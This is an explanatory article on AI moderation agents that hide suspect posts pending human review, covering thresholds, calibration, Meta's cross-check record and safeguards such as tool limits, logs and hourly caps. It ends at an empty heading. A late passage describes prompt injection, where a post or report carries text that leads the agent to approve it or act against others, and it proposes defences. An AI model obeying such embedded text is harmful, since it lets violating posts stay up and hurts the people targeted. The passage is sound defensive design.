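# Automatic holds and human review in content moderation by AI agents

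## How a post is held, reviewed and released

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on a forum or social platform and acting on those decisions. The Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation cases, reports in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that machines make most moderation decisions, and make them so fast that people have little chance to oversee them. One compromise is to have the machine provisionally hide a suspect post within seconds and have a person decide later what to do with it.

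A *hold* hides a post temporarily. A *release* ends the hold by making the post visible again, while a *removal* is the final decision to take the post down. A *moderation agent* is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that reads posts, applies written rules and can take moderation actions itself.

Most of the tools for holding and reviewing posts predate AI agents. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how volunteer moderators on Reddit work from a queue filled by user reports and by AutoModerator, a tool that matches posts against fixed patterns. According to the digital-rights group EFF, large platforms long relied on spam filters, keyword blacklists and the matching of known illegal files. Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content in 2017, and the loss of human reviewers in the 2020 pandemic pushed the industry much further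 toward AI. By 2025 and 2026, platforms were using, alongside trained classifiers, language models that read the written policy. Android Authority reports that Reddit's Rules Hub judges posts against the intent of a community's rule. Meta has also begun moving to AI enforcement.

In an invented example, a forum receives 100,000 posts a day, and 500 of them break its rule against severe harm (what counts as severe harm is a separate choice). The share of all posts that break a given rule is that rule's *base rate*, here 0.5%. One of the day's posts is a reply in a football thread: "Show up on Saturday and you're dead." It could be a threat, or one friend teasing another before a match.

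### From publication to score

When the member submits the post, many platforms first compare it with databases of known violating material and refuse to publish a match. This check matters most for images of child sexual abuse. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes publication as the next step, typically seconds after posting. Ofcom based the report partly on two years of talks with six service providers. The member's new sentence about Saturday matches nothing in the databases, so the platform publishes it.

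Next, a model scores the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines this task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a policy. The model receives a single prompt, q, containing a task instruction, the policy and the content. It estimates P(y = 1 | q), where y = 1 means a violation and y = 0 means none. The prompt can also include the author's user name, profile text and stated country. The model returns a label, the probability and its reasoning.

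An older trained classifier produces the same kind of number by learning from thousands of posts that people have labelled. It "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it. It infers the rule from the labelled examples, so a new rule means retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the post together, so a forum's owner can rewrite the rule without retraining the model. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model, and that running it on every post takes a lot of time and computing power. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look and sends only that to its reasoning model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same division of labour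 on large platforms, with language models reserved for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complex harassment.

A moderation agent can act on its conclusion, and often it can look things up beforehand. A model that only reads the policy and returns a conclusion, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is not an agent, because the developer's own software determines what happens next. *Tool-MCoT* (2026) presents a small model that can use text recognition, image captioning and object detection before it judges an image, and that learns to use them mainly on the harder samples. Discourse, a maker of forum software, has experimented with an agent on its own support forum. Discourse instructs the agent to judge every post, to consider context, user history and forum norms, and to give the priority "ignore" to anything that needs no moderation, and a script then handles the rest.

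With a classifier, code that a person wrote and anyone can inspect turns the score into an action, but with an agent, the model may choose the action. In that case, the safest way to limit the agent is to limit its tools. If it has a tool for hiding and queueing posts but none for deleting them, it cannot delete a post.

A *threshold* is the estimated probability of a violation above which the system takes a given action. Suppose the football reply scores above the forum's threshold for a hold. How informative that score is depends on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of posts scored 80% should turn out to be violations. A language model's percentages may not be well calibrated, and they can also be unstable. Kath and colleagues cite research in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence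 as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another.

### The hold and its neighbours

The reply disappears from the thread before anyone has judged it. Its text must stay intact so that a reviewer can read it and restore it if necessary.

Four other actions resemble a hold, and vendors often list them in the same menu. Discourse's AI triage tool, for example, can queue a post for review and hide it, which is a plain hold, but the tool can also queue and delete the post, or queue it, delete it and silence the author.

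Blocking before publication stops a post from ever appearing, either because it matches known material or because the site checks every post first. Human screening of all posts is rare. Ofcom names the adult site Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life as services that have done it, and thinks it suits services with a high risk of severe harm and few uploads. When software does the checking, blocking and holding are harder to tell apart. Khoros' *AI Moderation*, the documentation of another community-software vendor, describes two settings. Under "Required Review", a post stays hidden until the AI or a moderator approves it. Under "Selective Review", a post appears at once, and the AI hides it if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The post is visible for one or two seconds, which few readers will notice. The two settings therefore have much the same effect on someone whose post is wrongly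 stopped, since either way it stays hidden until a person reviews it.

A platform can also leave a post up after a classifier flags it and act only once a moderator has reviewed it. YouTube said in 2022 that this was its practice for most categories of potentially violating content. According to Ofcom, this approach means that fewer permitted posts are removed by mistake, but violating posts stay up for longer and reach more people.

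Demotion, or reducing a post's reach, is a middle course. The post ranks lower in feeds and recommendations or is left out of them, but anyone with the link can still open it. This works on a platform that ranks content for each user. It has much less effect on a forum where people read threads from top to bottom, because the football reply would stay in the same place in its thread.

A post removed automatically looks the same to a reader as one on hold, but no person has to review the removed post unless its author appeals. Platforms use automatic removal most readily for spam. Ofcom cites Pinterest's figures for the last quarter of 2022, when fully automated tools accounted for 99% of deactivations for spam but 3% of those for self-harm and harmful behaviour.

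In a current product from Gainsight, which sells software for online communities, several of these actions can depend on one score. According to the company's guide, *How to Use the Moderation AI Agent* (mdfahd, 2025), every post first passes through OpenAI's general moderation service. The agent then scores the post from 0.0 to 1.0, using a code of conduct of up to 5,000 characters that the community supplies. It also checks for spam, personal information and content unsafe for work.

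| Status | Score | What happens to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.0–0.4 | It appears in the community |
| Pending | 0.4–0.7 | It stays unpublished until a moderator reviews it |
| Trash | 0.7–1.0 | It stays unpublished, as a violation |

The middle band works like a hold that starts before publication. Posts in the top band are rejected and go straight to Trash, where moderators can still inspect them. The process therefore requires a human decision only in the middle band, where the automatic assessment is less certain. A post wrongly rejected with high confidence stays in Trash unless a moderator chooses to check it.

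Comments beneath the guide also raise doubts about whether the agent always keeps a post's original text, without which a reviewer has nothing to release. In October 2025 one customer reported that the agent had deleted a phone number from a test topic and then published the rest. Another could not find the original text of a post that had contained an email address, although the first customer's test suggested that the agent only hides such posts.

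### Queue, decision and appeal

The football reply now waits in a queue. A moderator using Khoros' *AI Moderation* would see its title, author, date and status there, next to a verdict such as "Spam (90%)" that opens to show the AI's analysis. The wait can be long when news drives up the number of referred posts, because the number of reviewers mostly stays the same. Platforms therefore sort the queue. Meta says it weighs how likely a violation is, how severe the harm would be and how fast the item is spreading. Speed of spread matters much less once a post is on hold, since readers can't see it. The delay does harm the author and the conversation, and sorting the queue only by danger to readers leaves out that harm.

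The *review window* is the time within which a person is supposed to decide. If it closes without a decision, an *expiry rule* determines what happens to the post. *Auto-release* makes the post visible again, and *auto-removal* keeps it hidden permanently.

Suppose a moderator reaches the reply in time. She opens the thread, sees that the two members have been teasing each other about the same fixture for months, and releases the reply. If a stranger had written the same words just after posting the other member's address, she would have removed them. This difference illustrates the argument in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that a written policy in a prompt is not enough on its own.

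Easy cases are probably the minority in such a queue. Samory's *On Positive Moderation Decisions* found that content approved by moderators in 49 Reddit communities was more similar to removed content than to posts that no moderator had reviewed. The approved content probably included some *borderline posts*, on which informed reviewers applying the same rule could disagree. A middling score does not identify these, because the model may also be uncertain about a post that reviewers would agree on. Gainsight's Pending status covers both, as "borderline or uncertain content". The football reply, for example, might score 0.5 only because the model never saw the rest of the thread, and a moderator who reads the thread may need ten seconds to be sure.

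A platform needs to tell the author what happens to a post. Khoros' software notifies the user when it hides one. The Oversight Board wants platforms to explain why a post came down and whether a person or a machine made the decision, and to let people add context on appeal, for instance that a post was satire or condemned what it quoted. Appeals normally follow a removal, but some services also let the person who reported a post contest a decision to leave it up. If a platform discovers that a fault has caught a batch of posts, it can restore them without any appeal.

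The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that are reversed. A moderator can reverse a hold by releasing the post, and an appeal can reverse a moderator's decision to remove a post, so anyone quoting an overturn rate should specify which review it covers.

### The two errors

A *false negative* is a violating post that the system lets through. In one Oversight Board case, a Facebook post in Polish showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves". The post called for trans people to kill themselves. Meta's automated systems missed the cues, and the Board later overturned Meta's original decision to leave the post up.

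A *false positive* is a permitted post that the system treats as a violation. For example, a nudity classifier removed an Instagram picture about breast cancer symptoms, although Meta's rules allowed such images and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta later improved its detection of this kind of context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent 2,500 items to human review that the system would previously have removed. The Board treats the original mistake as *over-enforcement*, which means hiding, removing or penalising more than the rules call for, whether through false positives or excessive penalties.

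*Precision* is the share of posts acted on that broke the rules, so false positives lower it. *Recall* is the share of all violating posts that the system catches, so false negatives lower it. Ofcom notes that providers can often adjust a classifier to make fewer errors of one kind, but it will then make more of the other.

Faster scoring reduces the harm from violating posts that the system catches, because readers are exposed to them for less time between publication and hold. It doesn't shorten the time a permitted post stays hidden, which depends on when a moderator reviews it. The football joke would disappear sooner but come back no earlier. It may even come back later if faster, cheaper scoring lets the forum check posts it used to ignore, since more posts would then go to the same few moderators.

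On many platforms, an account's record of violations determines how severe the next penalty is. The Oversight Board warns that automation works so quickly that violations can accumulate and lead to an account being disabled. If the system counts a hold as a violation before a moderator reviews it, a member could lose their account over posts the moderator would have released.

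## Deciding what an AI agent may hide before a person looks

A platform that lets an AI agent hold posts has to list the rules the agent may enforce this way. Which rules belong on the list depends mostly on how severe the harm is and how quickly it occurs, how well a machine can recognise the violation without context, and how fully releasing a post undoes a mistaken hold.

Severe harm doesn't always happen quickly. A home address posted during a quarrel can bring someone to the door the same evening. A false claim about a medicine may do as much damage, but over months, so a moderator has time to read it. Severity also depends on where the readers live. The Oversight Board describes the case of an 18-year-old woman in Pakistan whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. Moderators on many forums would see nothing severe in such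 a picture.

Machines need the least context for material that someone has already judged. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes how platforms turn an image into a *hash*, a string of characters that works as a digital fingerprint, and compare it with a collection of hashes of known images. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, does this for child sexual abuse material. A match hardly depends on who posted the image or what the caption says. But if someone adds a permitted image to the collection by mistake, the software will catch that image every time.

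A post that is held for a day and then released may have lost most of its audience. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, quotes Meta as saying that most views happen while content is fresh. Meta gave this as a reason to take violating posts down quickly, but it is an equally good reason to be careful about holding permitted ones. A delay does more harm to time-sensitive posts, such as a notice that tonight's match has moved to another pitch, than to a recipe.

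For eight common cases, the three questions suggest these defaults:

| Case | Default action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An image that matches a known child abuse image by digital fingerprint | Block it before publication; if it is already up, hide it and alert a trained reviewer | Every viewing harms the child again, and the match needs almost no context |
| A direct threat ("I'll be outside your house at six") | Hide it and alert a person at once | Violence could follow within hours, but jokes and quotations use the same words, so someone must look soon |
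| A member's home address, posted in a quarrel | Hide it | Software spots addresses easily, readers can copy them in seconds, and the thread loses little if the hold was a mistake |
| An intimate image that the person shown reports as shared without consent | Hide it on that one report | Each view adds to the harm, and the person shown knows something that the image doesn't reveal |
| A member writes that she is thinking of suicide | Leave it up and alert a person at once | Hiding it could cut her off from friends who would have answered |
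| Spam | Hide it, and give the author an easy way to object | It arrives in bulk and follows patterns, and a mistaken hold usually costs little |
| An insult | Leave it up; queue it if someone reports it | The harm is usually modest and depends on who is talking to whom |
| A disputed political claim | Leave it up; a person decides on any label or removal | A model can't settle the dispute, and the debate may be over before a release |

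The agent hides spam before a person looks, even though spam is among the least harmful things in the table, because software recognises it well and a mistake does little harm. Severity therefore can't be the only test. Some errors are still predictable. Meta says its spam classifier wrongly flags some reputable publishers because they post so often, and it exempts accounts like these from narrowly defined kinds of enforcement. A football forum might do the same for the club secretary who posts forty fixtures every Sunday. The Oversight Board set the condition that no such exemption should cover high-severity violations.

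Intimate images are harder to judge because a photograph doesn't show whether the person consented. The Oversight Board wants platforms to treat signs of AI generation or manipulation as a signal that the person did not. It rejects labels as a remedy for such images because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing them, whether or not anyone believes they are real. In two 2024 cases, Meta had added a faked nude image of an American public figure to its matching database because of media reports, but it didn't add one of an Indian public figure, which had no media coverage, until the Board asked. Private individuals seldom get press coverage, so the table relies on a report from the person shown. A forum that bans all nudity avoids the problem because the image breaks its rule with or without consent.

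Being fake is not automatically a reason to hide a political post. In its 2026 ruling *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered the removal of a deepfake of a local politician from Facebook because it contained hate speech against refugees. An agent enforcing a hate speech rule could reasonably have flagged that video without working out what the politician really thinks.

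### What happened when Meta left severe posts up

The best evidence for hiding severe posts before human review comes from Meta's cross-check system, which left such posts up until people had reviewed them. Cross-check, which Meta started in 2013, gives certain posts extra human review before Meta acts on them, to avoid removing permitted ones. One part of the system uses lists that included about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021, among them politicians, publishers, large advertisers and human rights defenders, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

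When software or a reviewer judged that a listed user had broken a rule, the post stayed up and other users could still like and share it. The Oversight Board wrote in 2022 that up to four further levels of review could follow. A regional team reviewed the post first. If it found a violation, the post stayed up while a second, more specialised team considered it; otherwise the review ended. Only the second team could order enforcement, and it could also escalate the case, in rare instances as far as Meta's global leadership.

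Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but final decisions took more than five days on average. They took about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. In the best-known case, a famous footballer posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent. The video was online for more than a day before Meta removed it. The Guardian reported that, according to an internal review, it had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram by then. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog.

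The five-day average probably overstates the wait for a threat or an intimate image, because Meta sorted the queue by severity and told the Board that the less severe posts waited longest. The video is stronger evidence than the averages. It clearly broke a serious rule and was in a queue that was supposed to put serious cases first, but tens of millions of people still saw it in one day.

However, Meta told the Board that the overturn rate for listed users' posts had ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. At the upper end, nine out of ten flagged posts turned out to be permitted, so hiding all flagged posts would mostly have silenced people who had broken no rules. The range isn't split by severity, so nobody outside Meta can tell how often the severe flags were mistaken.

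The Board therefore asked Meta to remove or hide content that its first assessment identifies as high-severity while further review takes place, rather than hide everything. Whether Meta hides a post or only reduces its reach should depend on the likely harm, and users should see a notice that review is pending in place of a hidden post. The Board also wanted Meta to hire enough reviewers for the volume of content it sends them.

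Meta accepted the recommendation in full. It said it already removed some "extremely high severity" content during review and reduced the visibility of some other material, and would explore further options. That is hard to reconcile with the Board's account, based on Meta's own answers, that posts remained fully accessible throughout review. Either the practice had changed or the exception was small. Meta also promised to set target times for reviews and clear the backlog, and it renamed the list-based queue in April 2024. But it refused to publish how many views posts get during extra review before Meta finds them in violation. Without that number, outsiders can't check whether another video could spread in the same way.

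### When the accusation is wrong

Hiding a post as spam will probably annoy the member who posted it, but hiding a photograph as suspected child abuse gives them reason to be frightened, because severe categories bring severe consequences, many of them automatic. According to Kayyali, a platform whose AI detects child sexual abuse material is likely to take it down immediately and share the hash with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The platform is also likely to suspend the account, or at least stop it from posting. Other platforms can then use the hash in their own systems, so one wrong judgment about a picture can also affect the member on services that never examined it.

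According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent the centre more than 2 million reports about child sexual exploitation in three months, over 1.6 million of them about shared photos and videos. At that volume, even a very low error rate would affect a lot of people.

Severe categories also contain ambiguous cases. A parent's new photograph of a toddler in the bath matches no known fingerprint, so a classifier has to judge it by nudity and apparent age, the same features that make it resemble abuse material. A reporter covering a massacre may show bodies. A woman who asks a forum for help by posting a screenshot of a threat she received repeats every word the rule forbids, and an agent that hides her post helps the person who threatened her. The Oversight Board says people often tell it that Meta removed posts that quoted hate speech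 to condemn or mock it.

The Oversight Board notes that under Meta's rules, only a team able to weigh extra context may decide on some violations of the violence policy, including certain threats against police officers. At the time of the Board's inquiry, about 0.01% of the content that Meta identified for enforcement reached reviewers with that authority through its cross-check program.

Platforms also make the opposite mistake of leaving harmful posts up, including when time is short. During the UK riots in the summer of 2024, Meta left up three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta's ability to judge incitement in images. It also found that Meta designated the UK a high-risk location only on 6 August, after all three posts had gone up. If a platform responded to the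 cases of the family photo and the quoted threat by never hiding severe posts before a person reviews them, it would have more failures like these.

It makes sense to divide the severe categories by how much context they need. A photo that matches the fingerprint of a known abuse image and a new family photo both fall under child safety. The agent can block the match outright, but it should hold the family photo only if a specialist reviewer is on call. The agent should also treat someone who reports a threat differently from someone who makes one. If the thread suggests that a member is quoting a threat made against her, the agent can leave the post visible and alert a moderator.

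### A hold without a penalty

People who favour hiding first can reasonably reply that the serious harm to an author comes from a strike (a recorded violation that counts towards a penalty), a ban or a police report, and that none of these has to happen when the agent hides the post. If all three wait until a person has confirmed the violation, an author whose post is hidden by mistake loses some hours of visibility.

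This removes most of the objection, though a platform has to build it carefully. An agent may consider a member's history when it scores a post, as Discourse instructs its experimental agent to do. If that history includes holds that no moderator has confirmed, one mistaken hold makes another more likely, and so in effect counts as a strike against the member. The software should leave unconfirmed holds out of the record it shows the agent.

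Putting "hidden for suspected child exploitation" under a member's name accuses him in front of the whole forum, whether or not the database records a strike. Other readers need only a neutral line saying that the post is awaiting review. The notice to the author should name the rule at issue and say that nobody has made a decision yet.

Police reports are the most difficult part. In the United States, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it, so an owner can't leave such a post in the ordinary queue as a precaution. The principle requires a trained reviewer who can look quickly. With a fingerprint match, someone in effect already judged the image when it was added to the database, so the reviewer mainly has to rule out a mistaken entry.

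Another drawback of holding posts without restricting the account is that a determined harasser can keep posting. He can write fifty threats in an evening, and the agent will have to catch every one. After several holds in an hour, a forum can make his next posts wait for approval, as long as that restriction ends when a moderator releases the held posts.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists two tasks that stay with people as AI takes over more enforcement: making the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, and informing law enforcement when the law requires it. A person is therefore involved before a report goes to the police, but an account could be banned without human review unless its owner appeals. For someone who wrongly loses an account, that is much weaker protection than a check beforehand.

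### Meta's narrower filters

In January 2025 Meta made severity the main test for what its automatic systems look for. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the company's filters had been scanning for any policy violation and would now focus on illegal and high-severity ones, while Meta would act on the rest only after someone reported a post. He also said that the filters would require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted by Kayyali). The narrower scope leaves more insults up, and the higher confidence requirement also leaves up some severe posts that the system rated as likely violations.

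Reactions to Meta's changes were divided. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* estimated that enforcement could stop in 97% of key policy areas, including hate speech, harassment and incitement to violence. That percentage doesn't measure how many harmful posts would stay up. In April 2025 the Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not said publicly whether it had examined their effect on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would harm some countries more than others, especially those in armed conflict. EFF condemned the looser rules on anti-trans speech announced at the same time, but argued that sincere reforms could protect both free expression and vulnerable users. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, looked forward to the results and recommended narrow, well-defined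 rules.

The first figures gave some support to both sides. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported more violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook and fewer removals overall, and said that Meta claimed to have halved its mistakes. This is the usual trade-off between false positives and false negatives. The digital-rights group SMEX doubts that the figures show even this trade-off, because the January changes also altered how Meta assesses and reports violations such as hate speech.

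Meta reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct between July and September 2025. About one removal in ten was therefore still a mistake, months after Zuckerberg announced the stricter filters. These figures cover all removals together, so they don't show how often Meta is wrong when it hides something as a threat or as child abuse, which matters most here.

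Despite the criticism, forum designers still have a fairly strong case for concentrating automatic holds on severe violations. Meta's plan is weaker in how it handles other violations, because enforcement then depends on who files reports.

### Reports as a weapon

Many forums hide a post once enough members have reported it. If the threshold is five reports, any five accounts can hide any post. Organised groups use this to silence people, which is called mass reporting. Meta says it puts human rights defenders and political dissidents on its cross-check lists partly to protect them from mass reporting. The lists that kept the footballer's video online therefore also keep some dissidents' posts online. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publicly mark some categories of listed accounts, including politicians and business partners. Meta refused, partly because it expected the marks to attract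 attackers and false reports.

An agent makes the five-report rule unnecessary. It can read a reported post within seconds, so a report can prompt a reading without counting as proof. Thirty complaints about an ordinary opinion then lead to thirty-one readings at most and no hold. (One reading would do, if the software groups the reports.)

The number of reports still matters, because fifty members who object to a phrase the agent considers harmless may know some local slang that the agent doesn't. A burst of reports should move the post up the queue so that a moderator sees it sooner, but the post should stay visible unless the agent's own reading supports a hold. The exception is the intimate image in the table, where one report from the person shown is enough for a hold. Someone could abuse this exception by pretending to be that person, so a moderator has to check the claim, but a false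 report would hide only one image in the meantime.

The forum can add two more protections with little effort. It can give less weight to accounts whose reports moderators keep rejecting. It can also prevent new reports from hiding a reply that a moderator has already released, unless they cite a different rule or the author has edited the reply. For example, supporters of the losing side might find the joke about Saturday's match and report it thirty times the next day. Since the moderator has already read that thread and released the joke, those reports shouldn't hide it again.

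### What the agent may do

Guidance specific to language models is still to come. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced in October that the Board was researching the subject. For automated moderation generally, EFF recommends that companies use it only when they have sufficiently high confidence in its quality and accuracy, and that it help people rather than replace them.

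An agent that holds posts needs to be able to hide a post, give its reason and alert a person. The reason should name the rule and point to the words that seem to break it, so that the moderator knows where to start and the author knows what to answer. If a post is urgent, such as a threat that mentions six o'clock tonight, the alert should ring somebody's phone rather than just add the post to the review queue.

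The agent should not be able to delete posts, ban members or change its own rules. A deleted post can't be released after review, and deletion sometimes destroys evidence that the police will want. A ban blocks everything a member might write later, based on a few posts. An agent that rewrites an unclear sentence in its policy changes the standard for every later post, possibly without anyone noticing. It may suggest better wording for a person to adopt.

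"Rules" here has to include the thresholds, the agent's instructions and the list of exempt members, which is easy to overlook. According to Meta, most of its employees could add a name to the cross-check lists until September 2020. Meta later restricted that power to a designated group. The Oversight Board wanted at least two teams with separate reporting lines to approve any automatic exemption from enforcement. On a small forum, two moderators could approve each exemption.

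**Logs.** For every hold, the software should record the post and surrounding text as the agent received them, the model and policy versions, the score, the stated reason, the time and the eventual human decision. The agent must not be able to edit this record. If a new model version starts hiding cookery posts because they mention knives, a moderator can look up every hold that version made and release the mistaken ones together. Moderators should treat the stated reason with some scepticism, since a language model generates its explanation as text, and that text may not match whatever produced the score. It also helps to log a sample of posts that the agent let through, because faults can prevent enforcement as well as trigger it. The Oversight Board asked Meta to search regularly for system errors that accidentally shield content from enforcement.

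An hourly cap on holds limits how many posts a faulty model can hide. Such a model can hide thousands of harmless posts overnight, while a person who starts hiding them will get through a few dozen before a colleague objects. The invented forum has 500 severe violations a day, or about 21 an hour. Suppose the owner caps severe holds at 100 an hour, and an update then causes the model to flag 5% of all posts (both figures are also invented). The agent would try to hide about 208 posts an hour, and the cap would stop it after roughly half an hour. Without the cap, it would hide 5,000 posts in a day.

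Once the agent reaches the cap, it should stop hiding posts but keep flagging them for the queue, and alert whoever is on duty. It can still hide posts that match a fingerprint, because those matches don't depend on the model. In a real attack, hundreds of threatening posts can arrive at once and exhaust the cap when the forum most needs them hidden. Separate caps for each rule limit that problem, and the person on duty can raise one after looking at a few of the posts. Checking how many accounts are involved, and how new they are, helps that person tell a raid from a broken model, because a raid often comes from a cluster of new accounts, whereas a broken model tends to flag posts by established members all over the forum.

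A cap does not prevent slow errors, because a model that wrongly hides ten posts a day in one dialect will never come near it. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes complaints from Meta employees that the company's automated tools handle nuance poorly, especially outside English. Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a system can do well on average and still do poorly in particular languages.

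Because the agent's instructions and the post share one prompt, the model can confuse the two. A member may write something that the model treats as an instruction to approve the post or to act against someone else. User names, profiles and comments attached to reports can cause the same problem. It helps if developers clearly mark which text the model should judge, but no known marking works every time.

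To limit the damage a manipulated agent can do, the surrounding software rather than the model should determine which post the hiding tool applies to. The agent can then at worst misjudge the post it is reviewing, and can't hide anyone else's. Text that appears to address the moderation system is also a good reason to send a post to a moderator, although some of it will come from members discussing how such systems work. The remaining danger is that text in a violating post will trick the agent into leaving it up. Fingerprint matching will still catch known images because it doesn't use the language model, and members can still report the post to a person.

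## Setting the confidence needed for a hold

An agent with permission to hold threats still needs to know how sure it must be that a post is a threat before hiding it. A forum can work this out by comparing the harm per hour of leaving a violating post visible, h, with the harm per hour of hiding a permitted post, c. Let p be the probability that the post breaks the rule. A moderator will decide on the post after T hours, whether or not the agent hides it.

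If the agent leaves the post up, the expected harm is p × h × T, because the post does harm only if it is a violation. If the agent hides it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c × T, because hiding does damage only if the post was permitted. Hiding is therefore better when

p × h × T > (1 − p) × c × T

The wait, T, cancels out, and the rest rearranges to

p > c / (c + h)

If an hour of a visible threat is 20 times as bad as an hour of a hidden joke, then h = 20c and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. At that threshold, the agent should hide many posts that are probably innocent. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. For mild insults, an owner might set h at only a quarter of c, which gives a threshold of 80%. With an invented score of 50% for the football reply, the agent would hold it under the threat rule but leave it up under the insult rule.

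The wait for review cancels out of the formula only if held and visible posts wait equally long. Suppose h = c, but moderators reach visible suspect posts after one hour and held ones after four, because the visible ones seem more urgent. A permitted post that is held stays hidden for four hours, while a violation left up stays visible for one, so the threshold rises from 50% to 80%. The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, which isn't true of a leaked home address or a notice about tonight's match.

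The wait matters much more in the choice between a hold and immediate removal without review. Both protect readers equally well, so they differ only in how much they harm permitted posts. If people read a thread for 24 hours (another invented figure), a two-hour hold does a twelfth as much harm to a permitted post as removal would. A 20-hour hold does five-sixths as much, and a post released after a full day returns to a thread that nobody is reading. Speeding up a slow queue is usually better than switching to automatic removal, though removal can look sensible when moderators are being paid to restore posts that few people will still see.

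### Who decides what the harm is worth

The formula needs only the ratio of h to c. To set it, the owner decides how many hours of a hidden joke are as bad as one hour of a visible threat, and nobody has to put a dollar value on a threat.

Any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, even if the owner never considered it. A forum that holds posts only above 90% treats an hour of wrongful hiding as nine times worse than an hour of a visible violation. Gainsight's agent withholds posts scoring 0.4 or higher. If its scores are well calibrated, that threshold treats an hour of a visible violation as 1.5 times as bad as an hour of wrongful hiding (h = 1.5c) for every rule in the community's code of conduct, from threats to off-topic links.

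On a commercial platform, the company sets the ratio and may count only its own losses. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) give an unusually explicit example in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Most of them work at Zefr, a company that checks content for advertisers. They estimated the cost of a wrong verdict from the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave, and the cost of a human review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay. This method assigns almost no cost to missing a threat that terrifies one person but drives away no customers.

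People disagree about h and c partly because different people bear them. The target of a threat bears h, the author of a misread joke bears c, and usually neither of them sets the threshold. Sometimes one group bears both. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that making a system less sensitive to a dialect, so that it flags fewer innocent posts, also gives the dialect's speakers less protection from abuse. People also disagree on principle. Someone who thinks that silencing a person unfairly is wrong in itself won't accept that c is just a matter of lost readers.

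Some of these disputes make little practical difference. If one moderator thinks a threat is 10 times as bad as a wrongful hold and another thinks it is 40 times as bad, their thresholds are 9% and 2%, and they will agree about most posts. But if one thinks an insult is half as bad as a wrongful hold and the other thinks it is twice as bad, their thresholds are 67% and 33%, which are very different policies.

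### When half the held posts are innocent

Because violations are rare, most holds can be mistaken even when the threshold is well chosen. Of the invented forum's 100,000 daily posts, 500 break the rule against severe harm and 99,500 don't. Suppose that at a loose threshold the agent catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted posts, and that at a strict threshold it catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

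| Invented setting | Violations held per day | Permitted posts held per day | Precision | Violations missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 450 | 498 | 47% | 50 |
| Strict | 350 | 50 | 88% | 150 |

Half a percent sounds negligible, but half a percent of 99,500 is more than all the day's violations that the agent catches.

The strict setting is far better for many rules. It holds 448 fewer permitted posts a day but misses 100 more violations. If a missed post stays up for as long as a held post waits, the strict setting does less harm whenever h is less than about 4.5c. For threats, where h = 20c, the loose setting's errors do 1,498c of harm for each hour of waiting, compared with 3,050c for the strict setting. In practice the gap is probably wider, since nobody may notice a missed threat until a member reports it.

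The 47% precision can't be compared directly with the formula's 5% threshold, because precision is an average over all the held posts, including the obvious threats, whereas the formula applies to the least certain post that the agent holds. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one adds 548 held posts, of which 100 (18%) are violations. That is well above 5%, so the looser setting is acceptable at that threshold, but an owner who thinks h = c needs 50% and should refuse it.

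A vendor's test results may not show this problem at all. On a test set in which half the posts are violations, the loose setting would have a precision of over 99%.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues measured this effect on posts from the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). They labelled 4,000 posts by hand, including 1,000 drawn at random and 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled. They judged that 2.7% of the random posts and 83.7% of the already labelled ones broke the rules. Gemini 3.5, given Bluesky's policy, had a precision of 88% on the already labelled posts and 55% on the random ones. GPT-5.6's precision fell from 87% to 31%.

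The random sample contained only 27 violating posts, so these figures are rough. Still, Gemini's results imply that it flagged about 1.5% of permitted posts, three times the rate in the invented forum's loose setting. Bluesky's own system flagged no permitted posts in the random sample, but it caught only 12% of the violations.

### Checking that 80% means 80%

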